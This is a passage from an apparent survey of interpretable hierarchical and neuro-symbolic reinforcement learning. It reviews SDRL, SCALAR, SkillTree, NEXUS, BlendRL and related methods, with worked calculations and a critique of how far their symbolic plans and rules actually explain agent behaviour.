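Exact sets were also too sensitive to small errors when the agent had to learn them from data. In a simulated playroom, the agent can use an object only if its hand is within 0.05 units, and the skill that moves the hand stops within the same distance. If the learned estimate of either range is slightly off, the planner may wrongly rule out moving the hand and then using the object. Konidaris and colleagues therefore replaced the sets with the probability that the agent ends in each state and the probability that the next skill can start there.

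They tested this version on a platform game in which the agent fetches treasure and returns. After running nine ready-made skills 4,000 times in total, the agent derived 30 symbols and 345 rules. A planner then solved the game in less than a fifth of a second, although the shortest solution takes 42 skill runs and about 3,800 small actions. One rule gives a leftward leap a 53 per cent chance of reaching the ledge and a 47 per cent chance of ending on the floor below, so a plan that uses it includes an estimate of the risk.

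A two-armed robot also learned operators for moving a bottle between a cupboard and a cooler, from 167 skill executions. According to one operator, driving to the cupboard has about a 4 per cent chance of flipping a light switch. This rule is readable but false. The robot never flipped the switch by driving there, but an error in compressing one recorded scene made it look as if it had.

The learned symbols have names like "symbol28". To interpret each one, Konidaris and colleagues generated sample states from it and looked at pictures of them. As with other invented predicates, people still have to supply meaningful names. In these experiments, people had also programmed the skills.

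### SDRL: plan, train, measure, plan again

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2018) divide the work the other way round in *SDRL*, with an expert writing the symbols and operators and the agent learning the skills. Their main test was the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player climbs down ladders, gets past a rolling skull, fetches a key (100 points) and returns to open a door (300 points). This takes more than 200 small actions, and an ordinary DQN often scores nothing.

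The system runs in a loop:

1. The planner proposes a sequence of symbolic steps, such as "from the lower left ladder to the key". It assumes that untried steps are very valuable, which makes it explore.
2. Each step becomes a skill, and a DQN trains it with a reward of 1 for completing the step and −1 for losing a life.
3. A separate component, the meta-controller, measures how often the skill succeeded in the last 100 episodes. Below 90 per cent, the step incurs a large penalty. Otherwise its value depends on the reward it brings.
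4. The planner receives the new values and looks for a better plan. The loop ends when it can't find one.

"Better" has an exact meaning here. If $\rho(s_i, a_i)$ is the learned value of taking symbolic step $a_i$ in symbolic state $s_i$, the quality of a plan $\Pi$ is

$$\text{quality}(\Pi) = \sum_{i} \rho(s_i, a_i)$$

and each new plan must have a higher quality than the last. Lyu and colleagues prove that the final plan is the best one if the meta-controller's values converge, though only among the plans that the expert's symbols can express.

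The expert defined six locations, from which the system derived 13 possible steps. The agent learned ten of them and used seven in its final plan. The plan goes from the middle platform to the lower right ladder, the lower left ladder and the key, then back through the same three places to the door. In ten runs, the agent found the plan for fetching the key after about 500,000 samples and reached the full 400 points after about 1.5 million. hDQN, an earlier hierarchical agent, could not reliably reach 400 points after 2.5 million samples.

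The loop drops steps that the agent can't perform, which makes the plan a more trustworthy explanation than an expert's plan alone. Three of the 13 steps were too hard to learn. Another, which led past the skull, reached a success rate of 90 per cent and then fell back to zero.

A second experiment shows why it can help to let the agent choose its own goal. A taxi earned 10 points for collecting a coupon. Delivering a passenger earned 50 points in the first task and 5 fewer in each later task, down to 5. From the eighth task onwards, delivering the passenger was no longer worth the trip. SDRL switched to a plan that only collected the coupon, while an earlier system with a fixed goal kept delivering passengers. Someone reading SDRL's new plan would see that the agent was no longer going to deliver the passenger.

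All of this depends on a hand-made mapping from pixels to symbols. Lyu and colleagues wrote code to find the player, skull, ladders and platforms on the screen, and they assume that such perception modules are generally available. They suggest checking whether the player and the key overlap on the screen to detect whether the player has picked it up. "The player has the key" would then strictly mean "the player has touched the place where the key was drawn", which is usually but not necessarily the same thing. They also assess interpretability qualitatively, offering diagrams of the plan and learning curves as evidence.

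### Learning the rules from experience

In *Interpretable Model-based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning using Inductive Logic Programming* (Xu and Fekri, 2021), the agent learns the operators instead of getting them from an expert. It uses inductive logic programming, a family of methods that find logical rules to fit examples of what is true and what is false. The examples are the agent's own successful and failed attempts to reach subgoals.

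In one test, a robot had to cross a map of 16 rooms, some with keys and some with coloured locks in the corridors between them. In plain words, it learned these rules:

- Going from room X to room Y works if a corridor connects them.
- It also works if there is a lock of colour C between them and the robot has the key of that colour.
- Reaching a room makes it "visited".
- Reaching a room that contains a key gives the robot that key.

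The search starts from the most general rule, that going from X to Y always works. If an attempt fails when a rule predicted success, the method adds a condition to the rule. If an attempt succeeds when no rule predicted it, the method creates a new one. For example, if the robot tries to walk through a wall and fails, the method adds the condition "if a corridor connects X and Y" to the general rule. If the robot later passes a red lock with the red key, the corrected rule doesn't cover this success, so the method creates a second rule. The robot can then practise choosing subgoals on the rules as well as in the real environment.

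As a result, the method needed roughly 40 per cent less data on the training map than an ordinary hierarchical agent and 30 per cent less than SDRL. The comparison is a little unfair to SDRL, because Xu and Fekri removed the expert knowledge it normally has of how steps change the state. The rules also sped up learning on larger maps with more locks and keys, because they refer to any room and any colour instead of particular ones.

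In another test, a robot had to visit coloured circles in an order it didn't know in advance. The learned rules showed that yellow was available only after red, and black only after grey.

These rules describe the environment better than they describe the agent. They can explain that the robot didn't go to a yellow circle first because it couldn't, but not why it chose red over grey when both were available. That choice came from learned Q-values for the subgoals, and the rules contain no preferences. The rules can also be incomplete: the robot in the rooms can hold only one key at a time, but none of the listed rules covers losing a key, so a reader might expect it to collect both. Xu and Fekri assume that logical rules are interpretable and didn't test this on people. The environment also supplied the predicates and their truth values.

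### Operators proposed by a language model

*SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gets its first draft of the operators from a language model. It gives the model the manual of Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. The model proposes skills with preconditions and effects, and writes code that detects and rewards each skill's success. The system discards skills that the agent could never start or that add nothing new. A planner then arranges the rest, and reinforcement learning trains them one after another.

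The proposals can be wrong, so the system checks them against actual play. After the agent's first successes with a skill, the system gives the language model a symbolic record of what the agent had at the start, what happened on the way and what it had at the end, and the model revises the operator. If the operator changes, the system discards the partly trained skill and starts again.

A learned skill can make up for a mistake in its own description and hide it, so the record of what happened along the way matters. Suppose an iron pickaxe needs three pieces of iron, but the operator lists two. The agent usually fails, but sometimes it picks up a third piece nearby and succeeds. Someone who saw only the start and end of those successes would conclude that two pieces were enough.

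The language model proposed 12 operators for collecting a diamond, and eight passed the checks. Its first estimates added up to 19 pieces of wood, 11 of stone and three of iron, but nine of wood, five of stone and one of iron were enough. Three revisions corrected the estimates. The table gives success rates in per cent after a billion frames of play, averaged over five runs. "Checkpoints" are saved games that let the agent practise a late skill without replaying all the earlier ones.

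| Task | Best of six agents without separate skills | SCALAR | Without checkpoints | Without checkpoints or corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat a plant | 55.3 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 0.0 |
| Collect a diamond | 46.9 | 88.2 | 88.2 | 67.3 |
| Enter the dungeon | 96.5 | 58.4 | 58.9 | 22.9 |
| Enter the Gnomish Mines | 0.0 | 9.1 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

The corrections made the biggest difference for eating a plant. The manual doesn't mention that a plant takes about 600 steps to ripen, during which the agent has to sleep, eat and drink. For the Gnomish Mines, most of the drop from 9.1 per cent to zero had already occurred when Zabounidis and colleagues removed the checkpoints, but they attribute all of it to the missing corrections.

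SCALAR did worse than the other agents at entering the dungeon. Those agents earned rewards for every achievement and learned to fight along the way, which helped them survive. Fighting isn't a precondition for entering, so it wasn't in SCALAR's plan.

The agents behind the 67.3 per cent figure for diamonds often succeeded with operators that required about twice as much wood as necessary. An exaggerated precondition wastes time but doesn't prevent success, so a plan can work well and still be wrong as an explanation of what the task requires. Understated preconditions are easier to notice. When Zabounidis and colleagues changed the game so that an iron pickaxe needed two pieces of iron instead of one, success fell to 5.4 per cent with the old operator and recovered to 86.1 per cent with the corrected one.

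None of these systems learns everything itself:

| System | Symbols | Operators | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Konidaris and colleagues | Learned, but without names | Learned | Supplied |
| SDRL | Supplied, with hand-written detection | Supplied | Learned |
| Xu and Fekri | Supplied | Learned | Learned |
| SCALAR | Supplied vocabulary | Proposed by a language model, then corrected | Learned |

SCALAR's plans also fix the order of the steps, even where the order doesn't matter. Rules that choose a skill at every step are more suitable for Seaquest, which has competing subgoals.

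### What the plan leaves out

Suppose the three DoorKey skills succeed with probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8. If their outcomes are independent, the agent completes the plan with probability

$$0.95 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.684$$

So the agent fails at some step in nearly a third of games, but the plan is "key, door, square" in all of them. The plan describes what the agent was supposed to do, but not whether each step works or how the agent carries it out.

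Small failure rates add up quickly. SDRL accepts a skill at a success rate of 90 per cent, and seven independent skills at that rate would complete a plan only 48 per cent of the time. (In Montezuma's Revenge, the seven skills in the final plan eventually reached 100 per cent.)

Treating the skills as independent is also a strong assumption, so their separate success rates don't guarantee how often the composed policy will succeed. The formula that Konidaris and colleagues use multiplies the chance of each step given that all the earlier ones succeeded, and these chances can differ from the ones measured by testing each skill alone. Suppose every skill always succeeds in half of all DoorKey layouts, but in the other, harder half the chances are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The averages are still 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8, which multiply to 68.4 per cent, but the agent completes the plan in (1 + 0.432) ÷ 2 =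 71.6 per cent of games, because the failures cluster in the hard layouts. The true figure can also be lower than 68.4 per cent, if one skill tends to leave the agent in a position that is bad for the next.

### Explaining a move inside a step

A plan doesn't explain single moves within a step. Rietz, Magg and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical goals contextualize local reward decomposition explanations*, address this by combining subgoals with reward decomposition. The designer splits the reward into named components, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each. Given the current subgoal $g$, these add up to the ordinary Q-value:

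$$q(s, a \mid g) = \sum_{c} q_c(s, a \mid g)$$

The sum is exact as long as every component is calculated for the same future behaviour, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

SDRL didn't use this method, but its rewards in Montezuma's Revenge would suit it, since a skill gains 1 for completing its step and loses 1 for a lost life. With made-up numbers for an agent facing the skull on its way to the lower left ladder, the explanation might look like this:

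| Action | Reaching the ladder | Losing a life | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump now | 0.80 | −0.15 | 0.65 |
| Wait | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.55 |

The agent jumps even though waiting is safer, because the penalty for the delay (0.20) is larger than the penalty for the extra risk (0.10). A reader who saw only the totals would know that the agent prefers to jump, but not that it accepts extra risk by jumping.

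The subgoal makes these numbers easier to interpret. In a room with two equally good keys, a reader can't tell from a high value for "getting a key" which one the agent is after, and the same move could start either route. If the reader also knows that the current subgoal is the left key, it's clear which key the move is meant to reach. Rietz and colleagues supported this with a qualitative analysis of examples.

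Reward decomposition still doesn't explain the estimates themselves, so the table doesn't show what in the image led the network to put the cost of the jump at 0.15. The designer also has to choose the components before training. An observer could estimate them afterwards by watching the finished skill play, but the agent would not have used those estimates when it chose its actions.

A subgoal may also be too narrow a context for explaining an action. SCALAR trains each skill partly on the rewards of the skills that follow it, so the skill for collecting iron learns not to rush to the ore if that would leave the agent weak and next to an enemy. The decomposition would need a component for the later steps of the plan to explain such a detour.

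## Can a short set of rules explain which skill an agent uses?

In a game like Seaquest, an agent can choose each skill as it plays instead of following a fixed plan. If a small decision tree or a few rules make that choice, a person can read why the agent is surfacing rather than fighting, even though a neural network still picks each joystick move.

### A small tree that chooses numbered skills

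In *SkillTree*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) built agents of this kind for simulated robot arms. In one task, the arm must deal with a microwave, a kettle, a burner and a light, in that order. Their method has three stages.

The first stage learns skills from recordings of the arm doing various things. The method cuts the recordings into short segments of equal length, and a network compresses each segment into a list of numbers $z$. It then replaces $z$ with the nearest entry in a codebook, which is a table of $K$ such lists:

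$$k = \arg\min_j \lVert z - e_j \rVert$$

Suppose the codebook has two entries, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a segment is encoded as (0.9, 0.2). The first entry is nearer, so the segment counts as an example of skill 1. A second network learns to reproduce the segment's actions from the current state and the codebook entry. The actual codebook has only 16 entries (eight in one of the environments), so segments with similar movements share one. After training, the second network serves as the low-level policy, and the entry determines which skill it performs.

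In the second stage, reinforcement learning trains a soft decision tree to choose among the skills. An ordinary tree sends a state either left or right at each question, but a soft tree sends it left with probability

$$\sigma(w \cdot x + b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

where $x$ is the list of measurements and $w$ and $b$ are the node's weights. A weighted sum of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 for left and 0.12 for right. Small changes to the weights change these probabilities smoothly, so reinforcement learning can adjust the tree directly. Each leaf holds a probability for every skill. The chosen skill runs for a fixed number of steps, and then the tree chooses again. During training, a penalty keeps the tree's choices close to those that the recordings make likely, because skills picked at random would rarely complete anything.

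A soft tree is hard to read. In the kitchen, the state has 60 measurements and the tree is six levels deep, so its 63 questions contain 3,843 numbers. The third stage therefore copies it into an ordinary tree. Wen and colleagues recorded 1,000 runs of the trained agent and used CART to fit a tree of the same depth, in which each question uses only one measurement. In another version, they kept only the more successful runs.

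The table gives the average number of subtasks completed. The two kitchen tasks and CALVIN, another robot-arm environment, have four subtasks each. SPiRL is an earlier agent in which a network chooses from a continuous range of skills, and VQ-SPiRL is a variant with numbered skills.

| High-level policy | Kitchen, first task | Kitchen, second task | CALVIN | Office cleaning | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
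| Network (SPiRL) | 3.08 | 2.82 | 2.77 | 1.48 | None |
| Network (VQ-SPiRL) | 2.97 | 2.04 | 2.10 | 1.69 | None |
| CART tree copied from SPiRL | 2.11 | 1.16 | 1.02 | 0.00 | 949–998 |
| Soft tree | 2.90 | 2.58 | 1.90 | 2.00 | 64 |
| Ordinary tree | 3.06 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.00 | 64 |
| Ordinary tree, better runs only | 3.25 | 2.62 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 64 |

The small trees performed about as well as the networks, which is impressive given that the tree copied from SPiRL did badly with about 15 times as many leaves. Some of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, though. In the first kitchen task, a tree three questions deep, which has at most eight leaves, still completed 3.03 subtasks on average.

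The jump in CALVIN from 1.90 to 3.00 also shows that the final tree isn't a faithful copy of the soft tree. Fitting it only to successful runs removed some of the soft tree's bad choices. That helps if the final tree takes over the arm, but anyone using it to explain the soft tree would miss the choices that caused failures.

A bigger difficulty is that the leaves contain only skill numbers. A person can read the rule "If the kettle is past this point, use skill 11" without knowing what skill 11 does. To find out what each skill does, Wen and colleagues made the agent use one skill throughout and measured how often it completed each kitchen subtask. The skills had different specialities, but a skill could complete more than one subtask, so a person can't simply replace each number with a name. The test could also miss a skill that is useful only after another skill has created the right conditions.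 In a successful run, the agent tended to choose the same skill several times in a row until it had finished a subtask, which makes the run easier to follow than if the agent kept switching skills.

### Giving each skill a goal

NEXUS avoids this naming problem by setting each skill's goal first. For Seaquest, Emunds and colleagues defined three skills: fighting enemies, rescuing divers and surfacing. Each has its own Q-value network and its own reward function, which is computed from a list of the objects on the screen. The diver skill receives a reward for picking up divers. The surfacing skill receives 0.1 when the oxygen refills. The fighting skill receives 1 when the score goes up and -1 when the player loses a life.

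These rewards make the skills' goals much clearer than a codebook does, but a skill's name can still be slightly wrong. For example, the "fighting" skill also earns a reward for delivering six divers, because that raises the score too.

All the skills learn from the same games, whichever of them is in control. If the submarine happens to surface while it is fighting, the surfacing skill can learn from that, because its reward function applies to any step. The learning target for skill $n$ at step $t$ is

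$$R_{n,t} = r_{n,t} + \gamma\left[\lambda R_{n,t+1} + (1-\lambda)\max_a Q_n(s_{t+1}, a)\right]$$

where $r_{n,t}$ is the skill's own reward for that step and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0$, the target assumes that the skill will choose the best action from the next step onwards. With a higher $\lambda$, it depends more on what happened next in the recorded game. Emunds and colleagues used 0.5 or 0.65 for the Atari skills. A skill's Q-values therefore partly reflect what happened while other skills were in control, so they aren't a pure forecast of what would happen if this skill carried on.

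The high-level policy has three versions. In the neural version, another network estimates how much game score each skill will lead to, and the agent uses the skill with the highest estimate. A person can see which skill is active but not why. In the symbolic version, the agent chooses a skill by following hand-checked rules. In the mixed version, rules limit which skills are allowed, and the agent uses the network to choose among those.

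The language model GPT-4o wrote the first draft of the skills, rewards and rules from the game's manual. The researchers then dropped a fourth Seaquest skill for avoiding obstacles, rewrote the rewards and set the thresholds, so that oxygen counts as low below 10 and an enemy as close within 40 pixels. They also derived the mixed version's rules by hand and wrote all the rewards for Crafter, a survival game that Craftax builds on.

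Rules can also come from recorded behaviour. *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) turns demonstrations into sequences of symbolic steps, then works backwards from the goal to find the conditions that made each step useful. It replaces particular objects with variables so that the rules apply more widely. In DoorKey, a demonstration could yield the rule "if the goal is behind a locked door and you have its key, open the door". Such rules depend on what the demonstrator did, unlike the NEXUS rules, which depend on GPT-4o's output and the researchers' judgement about what the agent should do.

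### Low oxygen and a nearby enemy

The symbolic rules for Seaquest are short enough to give in full:

1. If oxygen is low or all six divers are aboard, surface.
2. Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
3. Otherwise, if a diver is available, rescue it.
4. Otherwise, fight.

Suppose oxygen is low, an enemy is close, and there is no diver to rescue. The first rule applies, so the agent surfaces. This choice takes one check and doesn't depend on the enemy. The surfacing network may still steer around the enemy on the way up, but the rules don't show whether it will.

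The researchers put surfacing ahead of avoiding threats. GPT-4o's draft checked for threats first and would have done the reverse. The rules correctly explain why the finished agent surfaces, but they aren't something the agent discovered about the game.

The order of the rules also adds conditions that are easy to overlook. The third rule mentions only a diver, but it applies only if oxygen is not low, the submarine isn't full and no enemy is close. Someone who remembered it as "rescue a diver if there is one" would often predict the wrong skill.

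In the mixed version, the rules always allow fighting, allow rescuing if a diver is available, and allow surfacing if oxygen is low or all six divers are aboard. In the same state, they allow both fighting and surfacing, and the network has to choose. If it estimated a value of 40 for fighting and 46 for surfacing (made-up numbers), the agent would surface. If the values were reversed, it would fight. In both cases, the reader gets the same explanation, that the rules allowed both skills and the network gave the chosen one the higher value.

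Emunds and colleagues illustrate the mixed version with a state in which an enemy and a diver are both available and the agent fights. They suggest it probably fights because the diver is near the enemy. That's plausible, but it's a guess about the network, since none of the rules compares those distances. Their illustration also refers to a nearby-enemy condition that doesn't appear in the listed rules.

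### How often does the network decide?

Emunds and colleagues recorded how often the mixed agent used each skill, and it's possible to work out from this how much the rules leave open. In Seaquest, the agent spent 20 per cent of its steps rescuing divers, which was 30 per cent of the steps in which the rules allowed it. The rules must therefore have allowed rescuing in about two-thirds of all steps:

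$$\frac{0.20}{0.30} \approx 0.67$$

By the same calculation, the rules allowed surfacing in about 10 per cent of steps (0.07 ÷ 0.70). Fighting is always allowed, so the network had to choose whenever the rules also allowed rescuing or surfacing. This happened in at least 67 per cent of steps, and in up to 77 per cent if the rules never allowed rescuing and surfacing at the same time.

In the remaining 23 to 33 per cent of steps, the rules allowed only fighting, so they never forced the mixed agent to surface or rescue a diver. Whenever it did either, the network had chosen that skill over fighting. The rules can explain why the agent didn't surface (it had plenty of oxygen and too few divers), but not why it did.

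In Kangaroo, the player climbs platforms to reach her joey while monkeys attack and throw coconuts. The mixed agent collected fruit in 13 per cent of all steps, which was 46 per cent of the steps in which it could do so. It dealt with enemies in 9 per cent of all steps, which was 40 per cent of the steps in which it could. If navigating, the default skill, is always allowed, the network had more than one skill to choose from in somewhere between 28 and 51 per cent of steps.

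The network's choices also affect the score. When the researchers replaced them with random choices among the allowed skills, the score dropped in both games, and by more in Seaquest. They made each random choice last at least 20 steps to prevent constant switching, so some of the drop may have come from the agent reacting too slowly to danger.

### Scores, simpler games and noisy objects

The table compares the three versions with PPO and PQN, two standard ways of training a single network, and with NUDGE, whose rules choose joystick moves directly. An agent can score points without pursuing the main goal, so the table also shows how many divers it picked up and how far it climbed. Progress above 100 per cent presumably means the agent went on to another level. The simpler games have no enemies or other threats.

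| Agent | Seaquest: score | Seaquest: divers | Simpler Seaquest: score | Kangaroo: score | Kangaroo: progress | Simpler Kangaroo: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 915 | 6.7 | 0 | 550 | 33% | 33% |
| PQN | 1,361 | 4.8 | 0 | 950 | 47% | 41% |
| NEXUS, neural | 2,101 | 9.2 | 0 | 1,889 | 71% | 59% |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 2,229 | 12.4 | 9,417 | 1,030 | 84% | 52% |
| NEXUS, mixed | 2,186 | 10.8 | 2,483 | 909 | 86% | 72% |
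| NUDGE | 47 | 4.1 | 113 | 1,522 | 110% | 102% |

In Seaquest, using readable rules did not lower the score, and the agents that used them rescued more divers. In Kangaroo, the rules lowered the score, but the agent climbed further up the platforms. The scores vary a lot between runs, particularly for the neural version in Kangaroo (1,889, with a standard deviation of 1,771).

Much of the benefit comes from having separate skills. Emunds and colleagues also trained single networks on the same skill rewards, combining the rewards in three different ways, one of which used the symbolic rules to switch between them. All three did much worse than NEXUS, usually because the network learned one or two of the behaviours but not the others.

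When Seaquest has no enemies to shoot, the only way to score is to deliver six divers. PPO, PQN and the neural version picked up some divers but scored nothing, so they never delivered all six. The symbolic version did far better than it did in the normal game, because its rules had it go after divers and then surface.

Emunds and colleagues attribute the robustness to rules that switch off unnecessary skills. This explanation fits the symbolic version reasonably well, because the rule for nearby enemies never applies once the enemies are gone. But it doesn't fit the mixed version in Seaquest, where fighting is always allowed. The network could keep choosing to fight enemies that no longer existed, which might be why the mixed version scored only about a quarter as much as the symbolic one.

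The symbolic agent's progress in Kangaroo fell from 84 to 52 per cent when the threats were removed. Its fixed rules should then select either climbing or collecting fruit, so the drop probably came from the neural skills, which were never trained on screens without monkeys. Someone reading the rules would not have expected the agent to do worse in the easier game.

In Crafter, the agents had five skills: gathering resources, making tools, meeting basic needs, fighting and exploring. NEXUS learned all five, while PQN concentrated on some. When the game no longer required the player to drink, all three versions did at least as well as before.

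All these agents received the true positions of objects. To imitate a real detector, the researchers left out objects 10 per cent of the time and added random errors to the positions, typically about three pixels. In Seaquest, every method did much worse if it encountered these errors only after training, although the symbolic and mixed versions still rescued a fairly large number of divers. Training with the errors made the drop in performance considerably smaller.

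In Kangaroo, the errors improved every method's performance when they appeared only in testing. The researchers suggest that noise encouraged exploration during training, but this can't explain an improvement in agents that had trained without noise. The simulated errors were also fairly mild. When the detector missed an object, the agent kept using the object's previous position, and the detector never mistook one kind of object for another. The detector that labelled trees as the player in Skiing would be a harder test.

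### Are three checks really simpler than 24?

Emunds and colleagues compared the readability of NEXUS and NUDGE by counting rules, conditions and the average number of checks per decision. If a policy has $K$ possible paths to a decision, and path $k$ takes $C_k$ checks, the average is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} C_k$$

The four symbolic NEXUS rules take 1, 3, 4 and 4 checks, an average of 3. The first rule has two conditions. It takes one check if oxygen is low, but a reader must check both conditions before moving on to the next rule.

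| | NUDGE | NEXUS, symbolic | NEXUS, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| Conditions | 46 | 4 | 3 |
| Average checks per decision | 23.56 | 3 | 2.5 |
| What the answer is | A joystick move | A skill | A list of allowed skills |

The last row matters most because the two methods' check counts measure the effort of explaining different things. After 23.56 checks, a reader of NUDGE's rules has an account of why the submarine went left. A reader of the NEXUS rules knows after three checks that the agent is fighting, but a neural network determines whether it goes left, right or straight up. Emunds and colleagues say their figures cover only the rules, not the neural skills.

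A low number of checks is an advantage only if the rules still explain the same decision. The mixed version has a lower count than the symbolic version (2.5 checks against 3), but it leaves most choices of skill to a network. Removing all the rules and letting the network choose would reduce the count to zero.

The figure of 23.56 also depends on how one counts. Emunds and colleagues assume that a reader goes through NUDGE's rules in order and checks every condition of each rule that fails. But a rule fails as soon as one of its conditions is false, so the reader can stop there. If the first condition checked were always the false one, the average would be about 10.4. Many conditions also repeat (the 46 conditions use only 20 different predicates), so a reader who has established that an enemy is visible doesn't need to check this again for the next rule.

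NUDGE, on the other hand, weighs all its rules together instead of stopping at the first one that applies. Working out its exact choice by hand would require all 46 conditions, the degree to which each is true and the weights. Two of the rules for dodging an enemy have identical conditions, but one is for going up and the other for going down, so the rules alone can't show which way the submarine will go.

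NEXUS is still much easier to understand at a glance, and "it is surfacing because oxygen is low" is probably closer to what most people want to know than 16 rules about aiming and dodging. But NEXUS explains fewer of the agent's decisions, so the comparison doesn't show that it explains the agent's behaviour with an eighth of the effort. The researchers leave testing with people to future work.

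### Mixing logic and a network in every action

Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, divide the work by situation. Their agent has a neural policy that sees pixels and a logical policy that sees objects, and both propose joystick moves at every step. The final probabilities are a weighted average:

$$\pi(s) = \beta\,\pi_{\text{neural}}(s) + (1-\beta)\,\pi_{\text{logic}}(s)$$

A second set of rules can set the weight $\beta$. In Kangaroo, these rules give more weight to the neural policy when a monkey or coconut is close, and to the logical policy when nothing is around. The logical policy moves the player to a ladder on the same floor and then up it. GPT-4o wrote both sets of rules and the code for the predicates, using NUDGE's rules as a template. Reinforcement learning then trained the weights on the rules and the neural policy together.

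This explains the quiet parts of the game well, such as "it went right because the ladder is to the right". When a monkey approaches, the explanation becomes "the neural policy took over because a monkey is close". It gives no reasons for the moves that follow, which may be the ones people most want explained. A NEXUS skill is just as opaque inside, but its reward function gives it a stated goal. BlendRL's neural policy is simply trained to score highly, as Emunds and colleagues point out.

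Blending can also make it unclear which policy was responsible for a move. If the neural policy gives punching a probability of 0.7, the logical policy gives it 0.1 and $\beta$ is 0.8, the final probability is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58, nearly all of which comes from the neural policy. When $\beta$ is close to a half, both policies could contribute substantially, and neither would fully explain the move. Shindo and colleagues mention that handing control entirely to the policy with the larger weight could avoid this.

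In the paper's own tests, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a human player, the agent scored 474 in Kangaroo and 95 in Seaquest, compared with 112 and −4 for NUDGE. Setting $\beta$ with rules also worked better than setting it with a network in both games, so making this part readable didn't hurt performance.

When Emunds and colleagues compared the methods, BlendRL's lead over NUDGE in Kangaroo was much smaller (1,956 points against 1,522, with large variation between runs). In Seaquest, BlendRL scored 2,139, about the same as NEXUS, and picked up more divers (15.8 against 12.4 for the symbolic version). It averaged 24,756 in the version without enemies, with a standard deviation of 29,438. Emunds and colleagues attribute BlendRL's strong results in the simpler games largely to detailed knowledge built into its rules, which take more work to write than a few rules about skills.

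### Two dials instead of a choice of skill

In *Fuzzy Explainable Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Navigation*, Qin and Zhao (2026) replace the choice of skill with two continuous values, one for safety and one for efficiency. Their wheeled robot has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. One network turns the robot's 90 distance readings into these two values, which they call the behaviour mode, and a second network uses the mode and the other information to steer.

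The mode also affects the robot's rewards during training. Fuzzy rules, whose conditions can be partly true, convert the mode into five weights that determine how much the reward depends on speed, turning, progress, heading and closeness to obstacles. If the network that sets the mode were trained on these rewards, it could increase them by reducing the penalties, without improving the robot's driving. Qin and Zhao therefore train that network only on a separate reward for completing the task, which the mode can't change.

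In one run, the mode started at 0.46 for safety and 0.54 for efficiency. As the robot turned near obstacles, safety became dominant, the weight on collisions rose to 0.73, and the weight on turning fell from 0.68 to 0.35. Near the target, where obstacles were again close, safety reached 0.76. These changes are easy to follow and match what a careful driver might do.

They are weaker evidence about why the robot moved as it did. The steering network receives the compressed distance readings as well as the mode, so it could react to an obstacle directly and largely ignore the mode. The five weights shape training, but the robot doesn't use them when it decides how to steer. A better test than checking that the mode looks sensible on selected runs would be to set the mode to "safe" by hand and see whether the robot becomes more cautious.

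In another experiment, robots trained in two ways succeeded about equally often in a narrow corridor, but their modes indicated different priorities. This is a reason for caution in interpreting the mode. Both robots learned partly by imitating demonstrations. When the researchers kept imitation strong throughout training, the mode always favoured safety. When they weakened it after the first 20 per cent of training, the mode came to favour efficiency, which they consider more appropriate in a narrow corridor.

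After learning four increasingly difficult environments in turn, the robot succeeded in 89 to 100 per cent of attempts in each, while a standard method fell to between 42 and 80 per cent. But the part that estimates values during training contains 600 fuzzy rules, which is far too many to read, so a person can't necessarily follow every rule in a method with "fuzzy rules" in its name.

### Readable programs for desktop tasks

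Rules that combine written logic with neural judgement are also useful for automating computer tasks that people repeat often, such as filing expense reports. An agent based on a language model usually works out every click again on each run, which is expensive and unreliable. In *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use*, Suh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) instead turn the agent's experience into a program that fixes the order of the steps, the loops and the branches. The program calls a neural model only to find things on the screen or check conditions such as "the slide is solid blue".

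The program starts as a cleaned-up recording of one attempt by the agent. The system runs it, and two language-model judges look for the first mistake. The agent then continues from where the program failed, and a coding model uses that continuation to rewrite the program. In one example, the task was to make every slide's background blue, but the first program changed only one slide. After two rounds, the program edited all the slides directly in the file and worked in three out of three runs.

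Suh and colleagues measured how often a method succeeds on every one of several attempts. Small failure rates compound, as they do over the steps of a plan. If attempts are independent, a method with an 80 per cent success rate has only a 51 per cent chance of succeeding three times in a row. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on two sets of desktop tasks, with the agent using each of two language models.

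| Tasks and language model | Agent: one run | Agent: all three runs | Program: one run | Program: all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceBoard, GPT-5.6 Terra | 27.0 | 13.6 | 29.2 | 26.0 |
| ScienceBoard, Claude Opus 5 | 38.7 | 29.6 | 48.7 | 42.6 |
| OSWorld, GPT-5.6 Terra | 55.9 | 34.6 | 53.6 | 50.4 |
| OSWorld, Claude Opus 5 | 74.1 | 68.4 | 72.9 | 72.0 |

The programs were slightly worse than the agents on a single run of an OSWorld task, but they were more likely to work every time. They also cost 15 to 217 times less per run and were three to five times faster. These savings covered the one-time cost of creating a program after 3 to 27 runs on average.

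Putting decisions into code brings these practical benefits whether or not anyone reads the code. Suh and colleagues, who did the work at the automation company Simular, measured reliability, cost and speed, but not whether people understood the programs. The slide program is probably quite easy to follow, though a check such as "the slide is solid blue" still depends on a neural model's judgement of the screen.

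Longer tasks are harder for both the system and anyone reading its programs. On a set of tasks that take skilled people more than an hour on average, the programs solved 16.8 per cent in all three runs, compared with 22.4 per cent for the agent. The programs averaged 970 lines, and converting the agent's long recordings into code introduced mistakes. A program of that length may be too long for anyone to check in full, even if the rule on every line is readable.

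## How can a layered explanation be checked against the agent?

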